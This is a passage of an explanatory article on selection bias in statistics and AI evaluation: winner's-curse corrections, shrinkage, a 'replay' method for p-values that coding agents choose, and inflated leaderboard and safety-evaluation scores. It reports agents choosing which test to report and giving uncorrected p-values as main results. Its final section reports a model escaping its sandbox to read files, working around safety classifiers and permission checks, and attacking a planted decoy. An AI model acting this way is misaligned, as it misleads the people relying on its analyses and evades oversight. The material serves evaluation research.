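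Andrews and colleagues run this reasoning backwards. Their median-unbiased estimate is the true rate at which prompt A, once it had passed 50 percent, would have had an even chance of passing 55. If μ is the true rate, e is the standard error and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, the estimate solves

[1 − Φ((55 − μ)/e)] / [1 − Φ((50 − μ)/e)] = 1/2

The solution is 53.4 percent. If the tester repeated the whole comparison many times, the estimate would be too high in half of the comparisons that A won and too low in the other half. Replacing 1/2 with 0.025 and 0.975 gives a 95 percent interval of 35 to 65 percent. An interval that ignores the selection would run from 45 to 65 percent.

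The correction depends heavily on how close the runner-up came. The table keeps prompt A at 55 percent and changes B's rate.

| Prompt B's rate | Estimate for prompt A | 95 percent interval | Hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 54.8 | 43 to 65 | 43 to 65 |
| 50 | 53.4 | 35 to 65 | 41 to 65 |
| 54 | 38.5 | −37 to 62 | 40 to 63 |

The median-unbiased estimate stays close to the winner's uncorrected score after a clear win, but after a near tie it drops far below even the runner-up's score, and its interval includes impossible rates. A score just above its cut-off suggests that the true rate is low but gives little information about how low. In simulations of close contests, the median-unbiased estimate typically missed the true value by more than the biased, uncorrected score did.

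The hybrid interval prevents these extremes. It starts with an interval for each prompt, wide enough that both intervals contain their prompts' true rates 99.5 percent of the time. For prompt A, this is 55 ± 15 points, or 40 to 70 percent. It then solves the same kind of equation, assuming that the true rate lies in that range, so the result can't extend outside it.

In exchange, the hybrid interval has a weaker guarantee. The ordinary conditional interval is correct in 95 percent of the comparisons that A wins and in 95 percent of those that B wins. The hybrid is correct in at least 95 percent of comparisons overall, but it can be correct much less often in the rare comparisons that a much worse prompt wins by chance.

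With more than two prompts and independent errors, the best rival's score becomes the cut-off. If the tester runs every prompt on the same requests, the errors have some correlation r, and the winner's lead over that rival counts as 1/(1 − r) times its size. If r is 0.8, a one-point lead counts as five points, so the estimate in the last row would be 53.4 percent instead of 38.5.

### Intervals that hold for any selection rule

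The truncated curve is correct only if the tester picked the highest score. In 2013 the statistician Richard Berk and four colleagues published a method that doesn't depend on the selection rule. It widens every candidate's interval until all of them are correct together 95 percent of the time. The chosen candidate's interval is then valid whether the tester picked the highest score, the cheapest option or a personal favourite. Berk and his colleagues developed the method for regression, where the candidates include the weights in every model the analyst might select.

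For two independent prompts, the interval extends 2.24 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96, which gives 44 to 66 percent for prompt A. For twenty, it extends 3.0 standard errors. The interval is still centred on the inflated score, and it is just as wide when one prompt is far ahead as when all are tied.

Newer methods make the interval's width depend on how close the contest was. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) concentrates precision on the winner and near-winners, and its interval approaches the uncorrected one when the rivals are clearly worse. The hybrid interval stays slightly wider even then, because its first step uses part of the 5 percent error allowance. After a clear win, it extends at most 2.00 standard errors on either side, compared with 1.96 for an uncorrected interval.

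Evaluations of the hybrid differ somewhat. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compared it with locally simultaneous inference, an earlier method by Zrnic and Fithian, and found that the hybrid's intervals were narrower on average in every simulated setting. *Valuing Winners* found it more stable than resampling methods but too conservative. In its simulations, the uncorrected score was the least biased estimate of the winner's true value when the differences between candidates were large. When they were small or moderate, cross-fitting, which rotates which parts of the data are used to choose the winner and which to score it, did better.

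### A fundraising letter that won by a cent

In a 2021 version of their paper, Andrews and colleagues applied their corrections to an experiment by the economists Dean Karlan and John List, in which a charity wrote to 50,083 past donors. A third received a standard letter, and the rest received one of 36 versions that promised to match their donations. The best version raised $1.52 per recipient, with a conventional interval from $0.83 to $2.20. The runner-up raised $1.51.

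With such a narrow lead, the median-unbiased estimate was −$7.49, with an interval from −$47.66 to $1.42, even though a letter can't raise a negative amount. The hybrid estimate was $0.20, with an interval from $0.19 to $1.47.

Andrews and colleagues also simulated the experiment by resampling its data. The uncorrected estimate was too high in almost every simulation, by a median of 61 cents. The hybrid estimate tended to be 18 cents too low. The median absolute error was similar for both, at 61 cents for the uncorrected estimate and 64 cents for the hybrid, so the correction removed most of the bias without making a typical estimate more accurate.

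An estimate of $0.20 also looks too low because the matching letters raised $0.92 on average. The method assumes nothing about how the letters' true values are related, so it can't take into account that similar letters probably raise similar amounts. Shrinkage would give an estimate between $0.92 and $1.52.

### Shrinking toward the group

To shrink a winning score, the tester has to know what share of the variance in scores comes from real differences between candidates. Empirical Bayes estimates that share from the candidates' scores. Suppose the tester tries twenty prompts, each on a different set of 100 requests. The average success rate is 30 percent, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 7 points, and the winner scores 44 percent.

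1. Estimate the noise. A rate of 30 percent on 100 requests has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7/100, or 21 in squared percentage points.
2. Subtract it from the variance of the measured rates. This leaves 49 − 21 = 28 for real differences.
3. Divide to find the share of the variance that is real, 28/49, or about 57 percent.
4. Apply this share to the winner's lead of 14 points. This gives 8 points and an estimate of 38 percent.

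If the true rates follow a normal curve, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √(28 × 21/49), or about 3.5 points, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 31 to 45 percent. When all prompts face the same requests, step 1 should include only the noise that differs between prompts, which the tester can estimate from how often two prompts give different results on the same request.

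Hu and Tang tried shrinkage on language models that rewrite their own instructions. When they used 16 questions to select the winning rewrite, its measured advantage over the average rewrite was 5.0 points too large on average. Shrinkage brought the average advantage to within 0.6 points of the held-out figure. The estimated share was imprecise for any one run. Its standard deviation was 0.12 to 0.21, so a true share of 0.3 could easily be estimated as 0.1 or 0.5.

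The method is less reliable when a few candidates are very different from the rest, which statisticians call heavy tails. Suppose a typing error lowers the score of one of the twenty prompts from 30 percent to zero. The variance of the measured rates rises from 49 to about 94, and the formula counts nearly all of the increase as real differences. The winner's estimate then rises from 38 to more than 40 percent, though the winner hasn't changed. Hu and Tang had this problem because a few rewrites were disastrous. Using a normal curve made the measured differences look more reliable than they were, and their estimates improved when they used the actual distribution of effects instead. Heavy tails can also cause the opposite error, because the formula shrinks the score of a real breakthrough too much.

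The estimate also depends on the prior, the assumed distribution of true scores before testing. The prior must describe typical proposals, but a loop that accepts only apparent improvements gives a biased sample of them. Hu and Tang therefore took the prior from a pilot run. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the actual figure was 9.1. But the errors on individual tasks were large. In one setting the model predicted 5.9 points and the actual figure was 1.9, while in another it predicted 7.0 and the actual figure was 12.9. Each of these comparisons used only four to six changes.

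Andrews and colleagues found a similar limitation in data on American neighbourhoods. They simulated choosing the areas where children from poor families seemed to do best later in life. Empirical-Bayes estimates reduced the winner's curse in many cities but did not remove it. They explain that the common version of the method works when the true effects follow the normal distribution it assumes, but generally not otherwise.

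### Agents that were asked for a compelling finding

These methods need either a list of candidates or a known selection rule, and a language-model agent that writes its own analysis provides neither. But because the agent is a program, a researcher can reset it and run the search again. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, used such reruns to correct the p-values that agents report.

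They first measured the problem in 100 simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two points in time. They asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding", encouraged it to compare outcomes and groups of participants, and asked it to discuss how exploratory its finding was.

GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 98 percent of its usable runs, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54 percent. The statistical tests were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written and ran them on fresh data with no effects, the results were significant only 4 to 6 percent of the time. Almost all the false findings therefore came from choosing which test to report.

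### Correcting a p-value for the way the agent chose

Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate the correction with an agent that chooses between two analyses. If the first has a p-value of p, the agent reports it with probability 1 − p and otherwise reports the second. If there is no real effect, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent reports the first analysis half the time.

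The agent is more likely to report the first analysis when its p-value is small. Among the datasets on which it does so, the chance that the p-value is at or below u is

(u − u²/2) / (1/2) = 2u − u²

For u = 0.05, this is 0.0975, so a test meant to have a 5 percent false positive rate has a rate of 9.75 percent. Replacing p with 2p − p² corrects the rate. A reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975, and only a reported value of about 0.025 or less stays significant at the 5 percent level.

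With a real agent, nobody knows the selection probabilities, but reruns can estimate them. The general correction is

corrected p = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

Here a₁ is how often the agent chooses the analysis on datasets where that analysis gives a p-value of p or less, and a₀ is how often the agent chooses the analysis on all other datasets. If the two are equal, the p-value doesn't change. The formula builds on Sood's *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024).

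The procedure, called replay, works as follows.

1. The agent analyses the full dataset once and saves its chosen analysis as a program.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, often a tenth of the original size, and runs the saved program on each. This is cheap.
3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into those where the program gives a p-value at or below the original one, and those where it gives a higher one.
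4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, analyses subsamples from both groups.
5. Each copy describes the model and hypothesis it chose. Only then does it see the original agent's description and judge whether the two match.
6. The shares of matches in the two groups are the estimates of a₁ and a₀.

The subsamples contain no repeated rows, unlike those in White's reality check, because an agent might notice duplicates and change its behaviour. In early trials, agents spotted that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent time trying to explain the difference.

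### Error rates after the correction

Gunsilius and colleagues allow for the limited number of reruns by calling a result significant only if an upper 95 percent limit on the corrected p-value is below 0.05. They tested this rule with Luna on the simulated trials and on data from three published economics studies. In two of the studies they shuffled who had received the treatment, and in the third they invented a treatment that nobody received.

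| Data with no effects | Significant by the agent's p-value | Significant after replay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials | 97 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Published studies | 99 of 102 | 6 of 102 |

Both corrected rates are close to the 5 percent target, although with about 100 datasets each they are only approximate.

In a separate test with known answers, Gunsilius and colleagues told Luna which rule to follow when choosing among 108 regressions. The reported analysis had a p-value of 0.026 in each case. When the rule was to always report one named analysis, replay left the p-value at 0.026. When the rule was to report the most negative result, replay raised it to 0.035, and the exact answer was 0.038. Under a third rule, Luna reported the named analysis only if it was negative and significant, and otherwise switched to the most negative alternative. Replay then gave 0.366, and the exact answer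 was 0.350. The same reported p-value can therefore be decent evidence or almost none, depending on what the agent would have reported if the results had been different.

The correction also misses some real effects that fresh data would have detected. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, replay confirmed 49.5 percent of the agent's findings, while running the agent's chosen analyses on new trials gave a significant result 68 percent of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 88 percent for replay and 98 percent for new trials.

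### Immigration and the minimum wage

Gunsilius and colleagues then applied replay to two real questions, one of which was whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Luna received survey data from 46 countries and a request from a fictional pro-immigration group to lead with the most compelling finding. It tried six outcomes and chose support for helping the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate", which went against the group's position. Luna described its comparison of outcomes as a check on breadth, not a decision based on the results.

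The original p-value was 0.0123. The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 reruns where it looked at least as significant as in the full data, but in only 32 of 500 where it looked less so. The corrected p-value is

0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) = 0.030

The choice clearly depended on the results, but the finding remained significant.

The other question came from a study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. Asked for the most statistically compelling finding, Luna reported that the increase had added 2.97 full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. Luna chose this analysis in 12.6 percent of the reruns where the analysis looked favourable and in 7.2 percent of the others. The corrected p-value was 0.043, with an upper limit of 0.052,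 so the result no longer passed the test.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis of the restaurant data about 90 percent of the time, whether or not the result looked good, so its p-value of 0.041 needed no correction. It usually declined to lead with the most significant result. It sometimes recognised the study, but disguising the data made little difference. However, it had reported significant effects in 74 percent of the trials where no effect existed.

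An agent's behaviour can also change between versions. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents received a pro- or anti-immigration persona. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported significant results that matched its persona in 22 of 37 accepted runs, but Sonnet 5.5 and Luna never did. It seems safer to measure how an agent selects on the task at hand than to assume it behaves as it did elsewhere.

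### The agents' own corrections

Many agents in these experiments adjusted for multiple tests without being asked. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and used Holm's method to raise its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But the count itself depended on the data. In reruns on subsamples, Sol reported between 6 and 194 tests. In 200 runs on the full dataset with the state labels shuffled, it reported between 12 and 1,252.

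In any adaptive search, a valid Bonferroni correction has to count every analysis the agent might have reported. Sol's original list of 26 was too short, since between 25 and 36 percent of Sol's reruns chose an analysis that was not on it. Even so, correcting for those 26 would make the finding non-significant. The reruns chose 129 distinct analyses in total, and correcting for just 38 would raise the p-value from 0.027 to 1. Replay gave 0.053 because it adjusts only for how strongly the choice of this analysis depended on the results.

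The agents also applied their corrections inconsistently. In the no-effect trials, Luna corrected 58 percent of its significant findings, while the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. But each agent always submitted the uncorrected p-value as its main result, and the corrected figure appeared near the start of only 7 to 25 percent of the written reports.

When there was a real effect, Sol's verdict could depend on whether it happened to correct for multiple tests. Sol reported the same analysis for 49 simulated trials with a moderate effect, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. In its own verdicts, Sol kept 30 of the 49 effects. Gunsilius and colleagues kept 39 when they instead corrected by ranking each p-value among those from 51 no-effect trials in which Sol had reported the same analysis.

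### What replay costs and assumes

Replay needs many agent runs. The simulations used 240 or 640 reruns for each finding, the immigration analysis 1,000 and the restaurant analysis 3,000. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. A short pilot can show how best to divide the reruns between the two groups of subsamples. Dividing them this way cut the number needed by a factor of three to five.

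Some findings can't be corrected this way because the agent rarely makes the same choice twice. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials with no effect, none of 640 reruns matched the original analysis, and Gunsilius and colleagues counted those findings as not significant. A vague prompt such as "find me something interesting" makes a match less likely.

The method also assumes that selection is stable, meaning that the correction learned on small samples is large enough for the full sample. This can fail if the agent responds to effects that are hard to detect in small samples. Suppose it drops an analysis whenever another outcome shows a clear effect. An effect three standard errors from zero in the full data will be only about one standard error from zero in a subsample a tenth the size, so the agent may keep the analysis there. More reruns would measure its behaviour on small samples more precisely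 but would not remove the difference between that behaviour and its behaviour on the full sample.

Gunsilius and colleagues also make an assumption they call "trust your agent": the agent describes its analysis truthfully, writes code that matches the description, and judges correctly whether two analyses are the same. For the restaurant data, they had a stronger model check the matches. If an agent misdescribed its work, the correction could be wrong without any sign of it.

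The researcher must also write the prompt before seeing any results and leave it unchanged, because replay can't rerun the researcher's own choices. The observations, or groups of them such as countries, must be independent, which rules out a single series of share prices. Replay corrects the p-value but not the size of the effect, so the estimate of 2.97 extra jobs per restaurant is probably still too high.

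## Selection in AI leaderboards and benchmark reports

A researcher can correct an agent's p-value by running the agent again, but a reader of an AI leaderboard (a public ranking of models by their test scores) usually can't repeat the choices behind a score. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) describes 44 practices that can make reported results misleading, many of which involve trying several options and reporting the best. It doesn't estimate how common these practices are. The table shows where selection can enter a reported score.

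| What is selected | How it happens | Who usually sees the rejected results |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A developer saves a model many times during training and reports the best version | The developer |
| Random seed | A developer repeats the same training with different random numbers | The developer |
| Prompt | A tester words the questions in several ways | The tester |
| Scaffold | A developer tries several programs that let the model use tools and retry | The developer, unless the leaderboard lists every combination |
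| Scoring software | A tester chooses among programs that format questions and mark answers | The tester |
| Benchmark or subset | A developer reports only the tests, or parts of tests, on which the model does well | The developer, though outsiders can often run the missing tests |
| Model variant | A developer enters several unreleased models on a leaderboard under code names | The developer and the leaderboard's operators |

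Some of these choices have large effects. Leech and colleagues report that choosing the prompt can add about 10 points on hard tasks, and that small formatting differences made Llama-65B score about 30 percent lower on a general-knowledge benchmark with one scoring program than with others. As in a specification search, the choices multiply, so five checkpoints, four prompts and three scaffolds make 60 candidates.

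### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into scores. A model that leads another by d points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and did not have to publish every score. They collected 5,864 pairs of answers between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

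Singh and colleagues then simulated a developer who tests several variants and publishes only the best score. With 20 variants, the published score was about 50 points higher than with one. A summary in the same paper still gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which is the figure the operators disputed.

Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would raise the best score by only about 11 points, and that even this gain would disappear as new votes arrived. It added that helping developers find their best model is "a good thing". A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulated gain depended entirely on the researchers' assumption about how much the variants' scores would vary.

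### Luck and real differences in the Arena's scores

The formula for the expected maximum can be used to test both positions. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points with 3,000 votes. The errors should be nearly independent, because each variant gets its own votes. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for five pairs of models from the same developer on the Arena.

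The table assumes 3,000 votes per variant. It covers identical variants and variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example from Singh and colleagues.

| Variants tested | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 identical | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 50 identical | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 27 different | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| 50 different | 47.2 | 42.9 | 4.3 |

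Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for 50 identical variants and about 56 for 50 different ones. Both figures are too high because they use the approximation √(2 ln N). The operators' figure of 11 is a little below the 14.3 in the table, perhaps partly because tied votes add less noise than wins and losses.

The two sides were mostly measuring different things. Singh and colleagues count the winner's whole lead as bias, including the part that comes from finding a better model. The operators count only the part due to luck, and they are right that it is small when each variant has thousands of votes. A developer who picks the best of 50 different variants publishes a score that is only about 4 points too high.

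The larger real gain from testing more variants still makes comparisons between developers unfair. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival entered only one. The winning variant was better than the rival's single entry, but the ranking didn't show which developer generally made better models. The operators say any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, but Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could test privately.

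A real gain in votes may also not carry over to other uses. Singh and colleagues trained one model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent raised the model's win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on 500 Arena-style requests. Its accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. The operators object that an AI judge scored the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would respond.

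### How quickly new votes remove the luck

The inflation in the winner's score disappears immediately if the operators discard the votes from private testing and score the winner only on new votes. If they pool old and new votes, the inflation shrinks in step with the old votes' share of the total. With 50 identical variants and 3,000 test votes each, 2,000 new votes would reduce the winner's inflation from 14.3 to 8.6 points, and 27,000 would reduce it to 1.4.

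The operators planned to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Testing more than ten adds little to the amount by which luck inflates the top score. With 2,000 test votes each, the highest score among ten identical variants would be 12 points too high on average, compared with 15.5 points among 27.

New votes also have to keep arriving to correct a lucky early score. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had taken part in an average of ten or fewer comparisons over about seven weeks in 2025. If such a model started with a lucky score, most of the inflation may remain.

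Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The operators replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 11 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and a difference of 17 is unremarkable. Publishing only the higher score would overstate the model's score by about 6 points on average. That is a small error, but it could raise the model a place or two where the ranking is crowded.

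### Correcting the top score on 14 benchmarks

On a fixed benchmark, much of the noise comes from which tasks happen to be on the test. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this noise inflates the top score, for leaderboards that publish every model's result on every task. The method works as follows for a benchmark with N tasks.

1. Draw m tasks at random, with repeats, where m is N^0.9. For 500 tasks, m is 268.
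2. Rank all the models on this draw and see how far the winner's score exceeds its own score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the excess and multiply by √(m/N), because scores on the full benchmark are less noisy.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw a full 500 tasks each time and treat small measured gaps between models as real, even if they were due to luck. Drawing fewer tasks adds enough noise to make those gaps matter less.

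Xu and colleagues also used the draws to calculate a range of plausible ranks for each model. They put neighbouring models in the same tier if their 80 percent ranges overlapped. The table shows six of their 14 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected score | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
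| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| LiveBench, all tasks | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 1 |
| WildBench (users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. The two largest corrections were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

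On SWE-bench Verified, the correction of 0.9 points is much smaller than the formula for independent errors would give. A score of 79.2 percent on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the top score among 13 equally good models would be 3 points too high if their errors were independent. The correction is smaller because the models are tested on the same tasks, which removes much of that luck, and because some of the 13 are probably better than others.

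A correction of 0.9 points is still large compared with the leaderboard's reported progress. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The correction applies to the leaders in early 2026, so it is only a rough guide to the earlier records. Xu and colleagues estimated a slightly larger correction, 1.1 to 1.2 points, in their robustness checks.

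The correction was tested by selecting each winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half, using 200 random splits. Across the 14 benchmarks, it reduced the average size of the error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. On simulated benchmarks with known true scores, it cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 to 0.21 points. A typical corrected score was still off by about 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 without the correction.

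The correction covers only models on the leaderboard, so it will probably be too small if developers submitted the best of several attempts.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Yang and Chen asked how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being significant. Suppose none of a developer's k variants is truly better than a rival. The probability that the best of them leads the rival by at least z standard errors is

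p = 1 − average over G of [Φ((z − √r × G)/√(1 − r))]^k

Here r is the correlation between the variants' leads over the rival, and G is a standard normal draw for the luck they share. For each value of G, the expression in square brackets is the chance that one variant's lead stays below z, so its kth power is the chance that all k do. When the variants are almost identical, r is close to 1 and extra variants hardly matter.

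Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average score on six benchmarks. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. If the scores of its developer's variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead would remain significant with up to 17 hidden variants. Allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs lowers that limit to eight. With a Bonferroni correction, the limit is 11 whatever the correlation.

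The right correlation is hard to determine even when all the variants are available. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319. When all the questions were pooled, the variants' results had a correlation of about 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, so the smaller GSM8K contributed 91 percent of the noise in the combined score. The variants agreed much less on GSM8K's questions, so the correlation between their combined scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when they treated MMLU's subjects, instead of its questions, as the random sample.

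Yang and Chen tested 394 leaderboard leads of one model over a neighbour from another developer. Even assuming the developer had tested only one model, 391 of the leads were not significant, so the number of hidden variants made no difference to them. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Only one of the remaining three would survive a Bonferroni correction for 27 variants, the number Singh and colleagues had found on the Arena.

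Like other corrections for a fixed list of candidates, this one isn't reliable if the developer used each score to design the next variant.

### A set of plausible winners

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how often the top-ranked model is truly the best. It used data calibrated to a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and resampled the prompts. The reported winner was truly the best in 0 to 58 percent of the resamplings, depending on the benchmark.

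These percentages don't measure how much worse a wrong choice is than the best model. If twenty models are almost equally good, the truly best one will rarely rank first, but a user who picks another gets a model that is almost as good. The low percentages are strong evidence against announcing a single winner, but weaker evidence that users are choosing bad models.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* replaces the single winner with a set of models that could plausibly be the best, using a method called multiple comparisons with the best. The method resamples the prompts for all models together to find how far behind the leader a model could fall by chance, and keeps every model whose deficit is smaller than that. The sets contained the truly best model at least 95 percent of the time, but they had 8 to 35 members.

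The size of such a group depends strongly on the required confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier that Xu and colleagues found grew from 13 models at 80 percent confidence to 24 at 95 percent and 29 at 99 percent. Leaderboards that add results continuously also need wider intervals, because an interval designed for one look at the data is too narrow for someone who keeps checking. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) provides rank intervals that stay valid however often the leaderboard is checked, and tests them on 395 models.

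### How many tasks a close comparison needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many tasks a benchmark needs to separate two models. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the 5 percent significance level, the number is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one task. If both models attempt the same tasks and tend to succeed on the same ones, v is small and the benchmark needs fewer tasks. For models with 65 and 60 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.3, N is 1,028. Kotawala warns that a common shortcut with standard calculators gives about half the correct number.

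In 2025, the median new record on SWE-bench Verified beat the previous one by 0.8 points. Distinguishing a model that scores 79.2 percent from one that scores 78.4 percent would take about 8,200 tasks if their results had a correlation of 0.8. The benchmark has only 500, so a 0.8-point lead is four tasks. Even if the new leader solved every task the old leader had solved plus four more, an exact sign test would give a p-value of 0.125.

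Kotawala applied the formula to 40 comparisons among five openly available models on four benchmarks. In 11 of them, the benchmark had too few questions for a gap of the observed size. These included all seven gaps of 2 points or less, but none above 5 points. A Bonferroni correction for all 40 comparisons multiplies the number of questions needed by about 2.11, which raises the number of comparisons with too few questions from 11 to 14. The same correction would raise the SWE-bench figure from 8,200 tasks to about 17,000.

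When models are ranked, similarity between questions can matter more than the number of comparisons. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were too small for the benchmark to resolve. A Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons left that number unchanged, but allowing for similarity between questions on the same subject raised it to six. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that would take only 432 independent questions to detect. But the gap came largely from particular subjects, and after the adjustment for similarity, detecting it would take 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark has.

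### Correcting a score does not settle the order

Score inflation and uncertain rank have the same source, but correcting one may not resolve the other. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction by Xu and colleagues lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2 to 78.3 percent and the third model from 78.8 to 78.2. This makes the scores more believable but the order even less clear. The correction for WildBench's leader is only 0.1 points, yet that model shares the top tier with another. A set of plausible winners shows which models could be the best but doesn't correct their scores.

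Retesting only the winner on new tasks removes the inflation from its score, but it can't show whether the runner-up is better. That requires testing all the leading models on the same new tasks, with enough tasks to detect a gap that matters to users. When thousands of extra tasks are too expensive, the leaderboard can still report a corrected score for the winner, but it should report the close contenders as tied.

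## Which way selection biases a safety evaluation

On a capability leaderboard, selection luck makes a developer's model look better than it is. In a safety evaluation, it can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the tester or developer selects.

| What they keep | What they report | Effect of selection luck |
|---|---|---|
| The mitigation or checkpoint with the fewest failures | The model's failure rate | Too low, so the model looks safer than it is |
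| The prompts, tools or training that bring out the most skill | A dangerous capability | Too high, so the model looks more dangerous |
| The strongest attack | The attack success rate | Too high, so the model looks easier to attack |
| Test cases that an older model failed | A new model's improvement | Too large, so the new model looks safer by comparison |

An understated failure rate is usually the most harmful of these errors. If twenty mitigations all have a true failure rate of 10 percent, the best-scoring one would show a rate of about 4.8 percent, like the lowest-scoring of the twenty jailbreak prompts. A developer who publishes that figure understates the risk by about half and may release a model that needs more work. The same can happen with checkpoints, or with training methods like those that Anthropic's automated researchers kept.

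Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do on a test. An evaluator who tries twenty ways of doing this and reports the best score errs on the side of caution, although the developer may then add safeguards that block legitimate biology or security work. A limited search has the opposite effect, because users will try prompts and tools after release that the evaluator never thought of. The best score may therefore contain some luck and still fall short of what the model can do.

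Overstating an attack's success rate is also cautious, unless the tester uses that rate to judge a mitigation. Suppose the tester takes the best of those twenty prompts, which scored 15.9 percent, adds a mitigation that does nothing, and tries the same prompt on new requests. The success rate now averages 10 percent, so the mitigation seems to have stopped more than a third of the successful attacks.

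Choosing difficult test cases can distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10 percent of requests, but only half of their failures overlap. A test made from the old model's failures would show the old model failing every time and the new one half the time, although they are equally safe. Several tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) draw on cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff gives better evidence of improvement, with Astra receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

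### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

An existence claim is a claim that at least one input produces a behaviour. Wide search is the right way to establish it, and one reproducible case is enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in, to read files outside it. The model can therefore do this, however many runs the tester watched.

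A rate claim states how often a behaviour occurs on requests from some source. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Selection can make the reported rate too high if the tester reports only the settings where the behaviour was most common, or too low if the developer reports only the best checkpoint.

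No search can prove that a behaviour never occurs. If a tester draws 1,000 requests at random and sees no failures, the true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, by the standard 95 percent limit of 3/n. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked a decoy planted near a very difficult hacking task, while Sol did so 55.4 percent of the time. OpenAI warns that this result does not mean Astra would respect every boundary in other settings.

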